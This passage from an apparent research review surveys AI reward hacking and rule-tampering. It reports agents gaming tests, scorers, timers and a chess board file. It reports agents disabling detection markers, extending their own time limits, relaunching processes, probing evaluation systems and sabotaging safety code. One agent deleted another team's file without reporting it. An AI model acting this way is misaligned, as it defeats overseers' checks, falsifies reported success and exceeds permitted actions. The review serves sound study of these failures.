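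The penalty lowers the agent's reward for going where the predictors disagree. It can't help where all five are wrong in the same way, and they are not independent, because they share most of one network. Singh (2026) tested the released version in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* and found that the disagreement ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps, but badly understated their size. Only 4.6 percent of true values fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with the 68 percent expected if the spread were accurate. One cause is that the software feeds all five predictors their average at every step, which stops them drifting apart as errors build up. Letting each one continue from its own predictions raised the figure to 33 percent. A larger λ can compensate for a constant understatement but not for one that grows with episode length. Singh trained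 no policies, so how much this harms them in practice is unknown.

The ranking may also fail in unfamiliar situations, where an exploiting policy is likely to end up. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) examined a family of predictors and found that their disagreement correlated with error at 0.678 near the training data, but at only 0.027 for random behaviour further away.

Too much caution can keep an agent from making progress. *When World Models Lie* (2026) compared safety methods on a robot arm working near a vase. The method that treated every unfamiliar state as unsafe had the fewest failures, but it triggered its safety policy so often that the robot stalled. A milder option is to give doubtful episodes less weight in training. *HaWMPO* (2026) did this for simulated robot tasks and reached 63.7 percent success, 15 points above the starting policy.

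### Retraining on real data

Ha and Schmidhuber expected harder tasks to require repeatedly running the policy in the real environment, retraining the world model on the results, and training the policy again. This corrects the model's errors in the situations the policy encounters. Kieto's world model had predicted the right number of tower falls on its original data, but on games played by the final policy it predicted 1.79 times the real number. Continuous retraining cut that to 1.16 times. To isolate the effect, Kieto froze the old and new world models and trained the same starting policy in each. The policy won 49.0 percent of real games after training in the old model and 58.2 percent after training in the new one.

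The collapses happened while the loop was running, so retraining alone did not stop them. Kieto stopped them by removing the penalty for deaths and adding a penalty for straying from the policy that had done best in real games so far. With these changes, the policy won 70.2 percent of games on the Radiant side.

Jiang and colleagues retrained their video model once, on 1,000 episodes from the improved policy. They also started many imagined episodes close to the points where the policy tended to fail, so that the model had fewer steps in which to make errors. On real robots, average success rose from 51.1 to 80.0 percent with one arm and from 15.5 to 28.9 percent with another. An earlier method that relied on its world model throughout reached 64.5 and 18.9 percent.

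Alternating between retraining the world model and the policy can also reduce performance. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) reproduced a method that does this, and success on one task fell from 59 percent to 46 and then to 14.

The content of the new data also matters. Xu and colleagues added verified failures to the world model's training data. On the simulated tasks where the model had mistaken about 80 percent of failures for successes, that share fell to between 30 and 43 percent across four training runs. But in the run they report in most detail, the model also wrongly predicted failure for 38 percent of successful actions, up from 31 percent, and the robot's success rate across all the tasks did not improve.

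Even after retraining, Kieto's policy played well only in the parts of the game that the world model simulated accurately. It took more towers than the built-in opponent did. But the world model produced only 17 percent as many stuns as real games, and the policy rarely set up kills with stuns. The world model also let heroes survive fights that should have killed them, and the policy lost 3.3 heroes for each one it killed. The policy won no games from the other side of the map, though neither did the built-in opponent when it played itself. The project used about 46,000 real games, most of them to decide which version of the policy to keep.

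## Games and self-improving programs in which the rules may be changed

The agents in simulated worlds exploited rules that their designers had expected to hold. In some games and programs, however, changing the rules is allowed, so whether an agent has cheated by changing one depends on what the designers meant to keep fixed. Designers rarely write this down in full, and they sometimes leave it where the agent can edit it.

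### Baba Is You

In Arvi Teikari's puzzle game Baba Is You (2019), the rules are written in word blocks on the board. Three blocks in a row that read "wall is stop" make walls solid. If the player pushes one of them out of line, the rule stops applying and walls become passable. The player can also change which object they control. In an example from *Code over Words* (2026), forming "rock is you" transfers control from the character Baba to a rock.

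A small level in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) shows how this works. Count columns to the right and rows upwards from Baba's starting square:

| On the board | Column | Row |
|---|---|---|
| Baba | 0 | 0 |
| The words "wall", "is", "stop" | −1, 0, 1 | 3 |
| The words "baba", "is", "you" | −1, 0, 1 | −2 |
| The words "ball", "is", "win" | 7, 8, 9 | 4 |
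| A wall | 4 | −2 to 4 |
| A ball | 5 | 3 |

The player wins by touching the ball, but the wall is in the way. Three moves up break the rule "wall is stop", because the third pushes the word "is" from row 3 to row 4 and the words no longer form a sentence. Baba then steps down one square, walks five squares to the right, through the wall, and steps up onto the ball. A language model playing this level wrote that it needed to break "wall is stop", and its first move was to the left. From there it could push the word "wall" out of line instead of "is".

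The player can rewrite many of the game's rules, but no block on the board controls the rules that three aligned words take effect, that the player can push words, or that touching a winning object ends the level. If the state includes the positions of the words, the transition rule T never changes. The goal is to reach whatever object currently wins. The designers accept any sentence the player can build as a legitimate way to do this, but altering the program that reads the sentences would be cheating.

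Designers can also protect a rule by where they place it. In one level of *Baba Is AI* (Cloos, Jens and colleagues, 2024), "wall is stop" sits in a corner, where no push can break it up, and Baba starts trapped in a room. The player solves the level by replacing "baba is you" with "key is you". The player then controls a key on the other side of the wall, uses it to build "door is win" and moves it to the door. "Wall is stop" stays in force throughout, but it no longer confines the player, because another rule determines which object the player controls.

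### Language models in games with movable rules

Cloos and colleagues built their levels in a simplified version of the game to test language models. Each model received ten solved examples, then a picture of the starting board, and wrote a plan using three kinds of step: break a rule, make a rule, or go to an object. An answer counted only if it matched the level's winning plan exactly.

GPT-4o made no mistakes on four of the five kinds of level that only required going to the winning object and ignoring distractions. But after seeing separate examples of breaking a rule and making one, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash all had low accuracy on levels that required both. On a harder set that included the corner level, they scored 17, 15 and 20 percent respectively. Some plans referred to objects not on the board, and others assumed that a clear path was blocked. The models did not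 have to steer Baba square by square, so these were failures of planning or of reading the picture.

*BALROG* (2024) included 40 text-based levels of the same kind in a wider set of game tests. In *Orak* (2025), which used the original game, most models got no further than breaking "wall is stop", which the paper judges they did largely by accident. Only three models, all with some form of extended reasoning, built a valid winning rule. Models sometimes had a sound plan, such as forming "flag is win", but failed to work out how to push the blocks into place. *Baba is LLM* (2025) also found that reasoning about changing rules was still hard for the reasoning models of the time.

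*System1-Arena* (2026) gave a system three attempts at each kind of level. The system won one of three on a two-room level where it only had to reach the winning object, and none where it had to make a winning rule. Three attempts are too few to show much, and the scores from 2024 and 2025 come from models several generations old, so none of these results establishes a limit on what the strongest current models can do.

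### Nomic

Players of Nomic, a game that the philosopher Peter Suber created in 1982, can change every written rule, whereas players of Baba Is You cannot change the program that reads its sentences. On each turn, a player proposes a rule change and the players vote on it. Suber's original set has 16 "immutable" rules and 13 "mutable" ones. One immutable rule requires players to obey whatever rules are in force. The mutable rules include how votes work and how to win, which is to be the first to score 100 points.

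The players can't amend an immutable rule directly, but they can vote to make it mutable, which Suber called transmutation, and then amend it like any other mutable rule. Transmutation requires a unanimous vote. Amending a mutable rule also requires a unanimous vote at first, but only a simple majority after two rounds of turns.

The rule that requires unanimity for transmutation is itself one of the immutable rules, so the players can transmute it too. Suppose five people are playing and the first two rounds are over:

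1. All five vote to make the unanimity rule mutable.
2. Three of them amend it, so that transmutation now requires only a majority.
3. The same three make another immutable rule mutable.
4. They rewrite that rule as they like.

Until the vote on the first proposal, each of the other two players could veto any rule change. They may have agreed to that proposal for some unrelated reason, but by agreeing they lost their veto over changes to every other rule. "Immutable" in Nomic therefore means "harder to change", and only while the voting procedure stays the same.

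This kind of protection still stops any one player from acting alone, and it forces anyone attacking a protected rule to take a step that everyone can see. But the procedure that guards the rules is part of the same set of rules, so the final limit on players lies outside the text, for example in the others' willingness to keep playing with someone who abuses the votes.

Suber used the game to illustrate a problem in constitutional law, where a clause that governs amendments may also apply to itself. He argued that wherever people can change the rules, they may end up with laws that contradict each other or fail to settle what is legal. Under one of his original rules, which is itself mutable, the first player unable to complete a turn wins if nobody can determine whether a move is legal.

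The same weakness exists in computer systems. A read-only setting protects a test file from an agent that can't change file settings. An agent with administrator rights on the same machine can change the setting and then the file, without anyone else's vote.

### The Gödel machine

Players of Nomic can change a rule by voting, without having to justify the change. By contrast, the program that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in *Gödel Machines* may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

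A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. The proof searcher works from axioms, statements it takes as given, that describe the hardware, the machine's own code, what the designers know about the environment, and a utility function. The utility function assigns a value to possible futures, such as the total reward the machine can expect. The proof searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that switching to it is worthwhile. If u is expected utility, the machine switches only when it has proved that

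u(switch to the new program now) > u(keep the present code and go on searching).

The right-hand side includes the possibility of finding a better rewrite later, so a proof shows that making this change now is better than waiting for another. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal. In his essay *2006* (2007), he adds that this holds even for rewrites that destroy the proof searcher. The program can remove any part of its code, including the mechanism that checks changes, but the removal must first pass that mechanism's check.

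The utility function is also part of the code, and the machine evaluates any change to it using the current version. Suppose the machine gets one point for each problem it solves, and a rewrite would give it a million points for doing nothing. The machine would solve fewer problems after the rewrite, so it could not prove the change useful under the current function. Researchers have since designed learning agents around the same idea.

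The proof protects the goal as written, which, as in the example of the clock, may not be the goal the designers had in mind. If the utility function adds up a reward signal that arrives from outside, and the axioms correctly describe a way for the machine to supply that signal itself, then the machine could prove that doing so is useful. The proofs also depend on the axioms, so if the axioms describe the hardware wrongly, the proofs may not hold for the actual machine.

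In practice, nobody can prove that a change to a realistic AI system will improve it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool that runs tests to a coding agent. The tool may confuse an agent whose model and tasks suit a different setup, even though it seems bound to help. Developers of real systems therefore let a program edit code and then check the results.

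### The AI Scientist's time limit

*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system that uses language models to carry out small research projects in machine learning. The system proposes an idea, edits a template of experiment code, runs the experiment and writes a paper about the results. The researchers limited how long each experiment could run.

When some experiments ran over the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. Dharna and colleagues reproduce one edit that changed the limit from two hours to four. In another run, the system wrote code that kept relaunching itself, and the number of running processes grew until a person had to intervene. In a third, it saved a copy of its progress after every training step and used nearly a terabyte of storage.

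The researchers told Dharna and colleagues that such attempts were easy to spot and patch at that level of ability, but they worried about what a more devious agent might try. Their paper acknowledges that the system had very little sandboxing. It recommends restricting the system's internet access and storage and running it in a container, which separates it from the rest of the computer.

It is less clear whether the system broke a rule. Sakana AI, the company that announced the project, described the behavior as "modifying and launching its own execution script". A reader who examined the released code objected to that description. The instructions in that code don't mention the time limit or forbid changing it. The published edit appears to be in the experiment file, which the system was supposed to edit, while the released version enforces its time limit from a separate program. The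 researchers may have used an earlier version of the code, so we can't tell from the released files whether the edit affected the limit actually in force.

If the limit was in the experiment file, the researchers had put a rule they wanted to keep in a file they had asked the system to change. If it was in the separate program, the edit probably had no effect. In either case, the researchers clearly saw the limit as fixed, but the system could not have known that from the file.

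The researchers also benefited from the system's freedom to remove obstacles. In one template, they had forgotten to create the folder for the results, and the system detected and fixed the error in every run that produced a paper. A missing folder and a time limit both stop an experiment from finishing. A person would probably recognise the missing folder as a mistake and the time limit as a restriction, but telling them apart depends on knowing what the researchers intended.

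### The Darwin Gödel Machine and the missing markers

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses test scores where Schmidhuber's design requires proofs. It starts with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. In each round, the software picks an agent from an archive. That agent studies the logs of its earlier attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its own code. The new agent then attempts the tasks. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, because weak agents sometimes have stronger descendants. Agents with higher scores are more likely to become parents.

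After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on a subset of SWE-bench, which tests repairs to existing software, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. For instance, the agents had given themselves better editing tools and had begun to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. The improvements carried over to another language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had not been used in the search, the original agent solved 19.0 percent of tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 percent.

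The same paper reports a case in which a higher score did not mean a better agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model behind the agents, sometimes wrote out a command and its result as ordinary text without running the command when its input grew very long. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to look for agents that didn't do this.

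To detect false reports, the agent's software added markers to the log whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three tasks. On each task, it could earn up to 1 point for avoiding false reports and, if it made none, up to 1 more for using tools each time it called the model. The final score was the average across the tasks, so the maximum was 2.

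Over 150 rounds, two agents stood out. One scored 1.67 by solving part of the problem. Its ancestors had improved the records of tool use and tried several remedies, such as deleting reports of tools that the agent had never run. The other scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The model could still report tools it had not used, but the check could no longer detect this.

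The agent that had disabled the check scored higher than the one that had made real progress. Zhang and colleagues could see what had happened because the archive records each agent's ancestors and code changes. Their paper shows the code change as an example of "objective hacking", their term for this kind of reward hacking.

They had already taken the precaution of hiding the functions that checked for false reports while agents modified their code. Such hacking occurred more often when the functions were visible. But the hidden functions relied on markers produced by the agent's own software, which the agent was free to rewrite. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the agent corrupted the scorer's input rather than the scoring function. Only an instruction to the system making the changes protected the markers.

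The language model, the benchmark tasks and the program that selects parents were outside the agents' code. The markers needed the same protection. The paper suggests that future systems could include a part that the agent can't modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

### Successors in 2026

Later systems allow agents to change more of the process. Each still keeps something fixed:

| System | What the agents may rewrite | What stays fixed |
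|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Their tools and ways of working | How to decide what to improve, the choice of parents, the evaluation |
| Hyperagents | Also how to decide what to improve | The choice of parents in the main experiments, the evaluation |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Also the evaluators that judge their work | The labelled examples that test the evaluators, the scoring software |

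The Darwin Gödel Machine used a hand-written procedure to turn an agent's failures into a suggestion for what to improve. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put this procedure into the code that agents may edit. Agents from earlier runs on reviewing papers and designing robot rewards were then better at improving other agents. In 50 rounds on an unfamiliar task, grading olympiad mathematics, they produced a grader with 63 percent accuracy, while the original agent typically produced one that scored zero in the same number of rounds. Part of any gain from zero may come from learning to answer in the required format, as the paper notes for its reviewing task.

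The team prevented the agents from modifying the evaluation. They say this makes the experiments more stable and safer but rules out full self-modification, and they suggest changing this in future work. They also hid the final test tasks from the agents, but acknowledge that agents can still game the score they see during the search.

Other successors change how agents produce or select edits. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) bases each edit on comparisons between tasks and between lines of descent, whereas earlier systems typically used a single failure. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), AIDE² keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by the results of all their descendants. This could make a disabled check more harmful, because descendants inherit the code and the whole branch would look successful.

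*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) also lets the evaluators change. The system divides the search into periods, and a single evaluator judges all the agents' work within each period. At the end of a period, a new evaluator can replace the current one only if it scores higher on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that conferences accepted or rejected. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, so that it never compares results judged by different standards.

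The fixed examples limit how far the standard can slip. Let Q be an evaluator's true score on them, and suppose that each measured score is within η of the true one. Then

Q(new evaluator) ≥ Q(old evaluator) − 2η.

If measurements are accurate to within 2 percentage points, a replacement can be at most 4 points worse than the evaluator it replaces. This guarantee covers only the fixed examples, not the papers that agents write to satisfy the evaluator, which may look quite different.

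In experiments by Iacob and colleagues, a reviewer from the comparison system, whose evaluators could not change during the search, accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. They corrected for this by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and agreed with the known decisions 80 percent of the time, somewhat less often than the lenient one. But the correction is justified only if the accepted AI-written papers deserved rejection, and no human reviewer read them.

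The best evidence for changing evaluators comes from programming, where tests can check the final result. The system's coding agent passed 82.1 percent of unseen tasks, compared with 75.0 percent for the comparison system. For written papers, the average acceptance rate across four automated reviewers rose from 21.8 to 40.5 percent. Three of those reviewers came from other systems, and all three accepted more papers, so the increase did not come only from tailoring papers to the system's own reviewer.

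The result for mathematical proofs is weaker. The best agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7 from three automated graders, compared with 4.07 for a hand-designed system. One of the graders came from the same search as the agent. Without that grader, the agent scored 4.03 and the hand-designed system 4.08.

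## Agents that edited the board, the clock or the tests

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites code because its designers built it to. A language model asked to play chess or speed up a program often works on the computer that stores the position, runs the timer or holds the tests, and it may have permission to change them. From early 2025, evaluators reported models that made such changes without anyone suggesting it.

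### A chess game the models could not win

In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research told language models to win a game against Stockfish, a chess engine far too strong for them. Each model had a command line and a program for sending moves. The researchers did not specify a method, ask for fair play or suggest cheating.

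The program enforced the rules of chess on the moves it received, but it kept the position in an ordinary file that the model could edit. A model that replaced the position with one in which Stockfish was losing no longer had to outplay it. The designers had treated the record of the board as something the model would not tamper with, like the clock in the earlier example.

*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) gives the figures from the study's August 2025 revision, which replaced those reported in the press. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before it acts, hacked the game environment in 88 percent of its runs and never won by normal play. The earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36 percent of its 123 runs. DeepSeek's R1, another reasoning model, also tried to hack the environment unprompted. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only after the researchers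 told them that normal play would not work.

The design made it impossible to win honestly, so the percentages don't measure how often the same model would cheat in a game it could win fairly.

### Whether "win" permitted it

Some readers objected that the models had done nothing wrong. The models were told to win and given a command line, with nothing forbidden, as in a computer security puzzle. In one widely quoted run, o1-preview reasoned that its task was to win against a powerful engine, not necessarily to win fairly. The opposing argument is that a win in chess is a result reached under the rules of chess. Few people told to beat a grandmaster would think that rearranging the pieces counted. Ward takes neither side on blame and says that nothing malfunctioned, because the models pursued the goal they had been given through a loophole that nobody had intended.

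Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, tested how much the wording of the instructions matters, using a newer model and a milder shortcut. Hoang told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that the test measured "your ability" to play chess against the best algorithms, and the model could run a chess engine on the same machine. It used the engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed this in its final answer. Hoang argued that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. When Hoang added a definition requiring the judgments to come from the model's own thinking, it used the engine in none of five games.

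Five games is a small sample. A model that still used the engine 45 percent of the time would go five games without it about once in 20 tries. But a fall from 20 out of 20 is too large to be chance, so the wording clearly changed what the model did. It is less clear that the model had misunderstood the first version. The definition works as a prohibition, so a model that had understood the first version might also stop once somebody spelled out the rule. The model didn't mention the engine in its final answer, which fits somewhat better with its having understood, though such an omission is weak evidence of intent.

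### Timers and scoring code

METR, which tests how well models can develop software and do AI research, found similar behaviour in tasks with clearer instructions. It tries its tasks on people first to check that the instructions make sense. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes o3 changing tests or scoring code, obtaining the answer that the scorer used for comparison, and exploiting other loopholes. METR also asked the model about this behaviour.

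When asked to write a fast routine for a graphics chip, o3 found the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned it. It also interfered with the timing so that its program seemed to take almost no time. In another case, o3 changed what "equal" meant on the computer so that any output matched the expected one. In a third, it replaced the evaluator with a version that always reported a perfect score.

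The first example combines the clock problem from the beginning of the report with copying the answer, which does not alter the scorer. CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI models, distinguishes obtaining the answer, which it calls "solution contamination", from exploiting the scorer, which it calls "grader gaming".

How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. On HCAST, a large set of software tasks, METR found reward hacking in 0.7 percent of runs. On RE-Bench, a smaller set of research tasks, it was more than 43 times as common, which works out at about 30 percent, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually did it in every run. METR suggests that the model could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to get round and may have drawn attention to it. The tasks were also harder, and the software around the model was different, so the comparison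 can't isolate the effect of seeing the scorer. (The rates come from a version of o3 that METR tested before release, though it saw similar results with the released one.)

All of these rates are minimums. On RE-Bench, METR looked for suspiciously high scores and then read every run of the affected tasks. HCAST scores can't exceed 1, so cheating doesn't stand out in the scores, and METR instead had another model flag suspicious runs for people to check. When METR tried both methods on an older model's runs, it found five cases in total, but only two of them turned up with both methods.

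Even a careful reader sometimes can't tell whether a run counts as reward hacking. On one programming task, models often wrote code to read an answer file that did not exist. METR counted these runs as reward hacking because the models seemed to have learned the habit in training, but conceded that it wasn't clear this was cheating. It left another task, which allowed only certain operations, out of the count because it couldn't tell whether models that used other operations were cheating or had forgotten the restriction.

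### What the models said when asked

After o3 produced the plan to copy the answer and interfere with the timing, METR asked it whether this matched what the user intended. It answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its shortcut was what the user wanted.

METR contrasts this with the boat in CoastRunners, which had no idea what a race was. Such ignorance can't explain o3's behaviour on the tasks where it answered "no". A judgment made afterwards doesn't prove that o3 had the same thought while it was acting, but METR also had some evidence of its reasoning at the time. In a pilot with OpenAI, METR wrote a classifier, which OpenAI ran over 2,752 of METR's earlier queries to o3. OpenAI then shared the chains of thought for the 15 highest-scoring queries and ten random others. In the high-scoring ones, o3 reasoned about the hack in much the same terms as in its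 output.

METR added one of four instructions to a single task, ran each version 20 times with o3 and counted how often the model's first response contained a plan to hack. Telling o3 to use the intended method, not to cheat or not to reward hack had almost no effect, and most responses still contained such a plan. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with real consequences, 14 of 20 responses did. METR acknowledges that the model could probably tell that this scenario was contrived.

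METR's human testers earned money for high scores, and METR knows of only one who cheated the way the models did. The testers had easier ways to gain an advantage, though, such as starting their clock late, which happened on rare occasions.

Later results on both questions are mixed. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an analysis of cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated target within set limits. The analysis counts any action outside those limits or against the rules as cheating. All of the models attempted to cheat, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives their number as five. When AISI asked the models about their behaviour, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.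 Some called it allowed, which AISI says may have been a genuine misunderstanding. Often the chain of thought contained no reasoning about the cheating action. In other cases, the model considered whether the action would be cheating and then went ahead.

One of these tests was impossible to solve because AISI had set it up wrongly. The model ran code on an internet service outside its test environment to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems and access the scoring. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

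Instructions had more effect in *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode. It ran 22 models on 23 hacking exercises under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. Models cheated in 33.0 percent of runs under the ordinary prompt and 8.5 percent under the strictest, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant failure. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating under the strictest prompt, and four models cheated more when given the anti-cheating prompts. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the evaluation's own systems.

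Dreadnode's result is compatible with METR's. METR tested its instructions on one model and one task, on which that model was already strongly inclined to cheat. Dreadnode averaged over many models and counted web searches as cheating, which models can easily do without. Cheating still inflated the scores considerably. Under the ordinary prompt, models passed 41.5 percent of Dreadnode's exercises on average but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating.

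### Training a model towards tampering

A model gets no reward for its score in an evaluation, so METR treats cheating there as a habit learned in training, where cheating was rewarded. Two Anthropic studies examined that learning directly.

Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, asked whether mild forms of gaming lead to serious ones. They used reinforcement learning to train a model on a series of tasks, each with a flaw that rewarded worse behaviour than the last. In the first, the model got a higher reward for agreeing with the user's politics. In a later one, it could get a higher reward by altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave the model a task held out of training, in which it had access to the code that computed its reward.

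The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials. In seven of the 45, it also changed the tests that would have revealed the edit. A comparison model trained only to be helpful never rewrote its reward in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times, so the difference comes from the training series.

The study supports the limited claim that a model can go from flattery to editing its own reward without any training on reward editing. The researchers had designed the steps to lead there, and even then the model almost never edited its reward. Retraining the model to behave well on the early tasks reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it, and adding ordinary harmlessness training did not prevent it.

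### What else changes when a model learns to cheat

The second study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, examined what happens after a model learns to cheat. The researchers chose programming tasks from the real training of Anthropic's Claude models because the scoring had known weaknesses. They taught a model about possible cheats, either through documents describing them or through its instructions, then trained it on the tasks. The cheats made the tests report success for code that did not work.

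The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the time the cheating took hold, it also did worse on tests for other bad behaviour, which the training had never rewarded. It cooperated with people who had harmful aims and reasoned about harmful goals of its own. When the researchers asked it to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of cases, in ways that would have made reward hacking harder to detect.

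After standard safety training, the model behaved well in tests that looked like conversations. But it still misbehaved on agentic tasks, in which a model carries out work with tools, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. A developer who tested only conversations would have concluded that the training had worked.

The researchers supplied the knowledge of the cheats and picked tasks where the cheats would work, so the study can't show how often a model would get into this state by itself. It does show that real production tasks are enough to produce this state once a model knows the cheats. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Anthropic published further research in August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

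### Permission to cheat

METR warns against penalising a model when a monitor catches it cheating in training, because this also rewards cheating that the monitor misses. It prefers to use the monitor to find the flaw in the scorer and then fix it. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that preventing the cheating also prevented the model's other misbehaviour, and that more varied safety training helped too.

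Their third remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to permit the cheating. They changed one line of the model's instructions during training to say that reward hacking was acceptable on these tasks. The model still cheated in more than 99 percent of cases, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic has confirmed it uses the technique in training Claude.

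The proposed explanation is that what the model learns about itself depends on whether its instructions allow the cheat. If training rewards cheating that is plainly wrong, it strengthens whatever in the model produces wrongdoing in general. If the instructions allow the cheat, the model is obeying them, and much less carries over to other situations. The reward and the code the model writes can be identical in both cases. The only difference is that the intended rules now match what the scorer already accepts.

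The technique therefore limits damage but leaves the scorer broken, and the model's work on those tasks remains useless. The good behaviour may also be less general than it looks. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues in its subtitle that common interventions "can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers". If so, a model that behaves well in most tests could still misbehave in situations that resemble its training.

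Permitting a model to cheat during training changes what it learns from cheating that would happen anyway, but giving that permission after training can cause cheating that would not otherwise happen, as experiments with groups of agents have since shown.

### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It includes a reward hacking test of 20 models on ordinary tasks, and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant.

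| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The test counts three kinds of behaviour: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. Only the first is tampering in the sense used here. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The agent did what the instruction literally asked and didn't change the scorer or the rules.

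Small differences in rank mean little. For example, the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, which covers most of the distance between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be noise. Gray Swan pays for its own public tests but also sells private ones to AI developers, and it has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

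A low rate in late 2026 next to o3's in 2025 looks like progress, and it may be, but the tests measure different things.

| Test | What counts as cheating | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Palisade's chess game, from Ward | Hacking the game environment | 88% for o3 |
| METR | Changing tests or scoring code, obtaining the scorer's answer, other loopholes | 0.7% or about 30% for o3, depending on the tasks |
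| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | Skipping checks, inferring answers from nearby data, tampering with scoring functions | 0% to 13.9% across 13 models |
| Kouremetis | Finding published solutions, reading answers from the test's own systems | 33.0% on average under the ordinary prompt |
| Gray Swan | Tampering, defeating the purpose of the goal, crossing boundaries | 0.8% to 62.8% across 20 models |

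Whether the task can be solved honestly matters as much as the definition. Stockfish was unbeatable, whereas Gray Swan describes its tasks as ordinary. The differences between models seem to come from how developers train them. AISI found that more capable models did not clearly cheat more or less often, and concluded that training methods, including alignment training, substantially shape the behaviour.

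Studies also report different rates of cheating because they detect it differently. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three detection methods on programming tasks where agents could easily edit the test files or write in the expected answers: running tests the agent had not seen, checking for changes to the test files, and having a language model judge the work. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the unseen tests added very little. A check for edited files finds only one kind of cheating, so a study that relied on it alone would report a lower rate for the same behaviour.

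### Cheating that spreads between agents

Most of these tests give a task to a single agent, but companies increasingly run agents in groups that read and reuse each other's work. In a Google DeepMind experiment with 100 such agents, 14 percent cheated despite instructions not to, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The agents were proving mathematical statements for an automatic checker. One found that it could change what the symbols in a statement meant, so that the checker accepted an unproven conjecture as proved. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library where other agents looked for good techniques, and soon the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

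A single episode can't show whether the library influenced the agents or many of them would have found the same trick without it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, set up 17 experiments to distinguish these possibilities, fixing the design and predictions of each in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

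Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed that test. The instructions forbade agents to change or bypass the tests or to write code for specific test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test by breaking these rules. It could do this by editing the test file, or without editing it, for example by making its program return the wrong answer for that one input.

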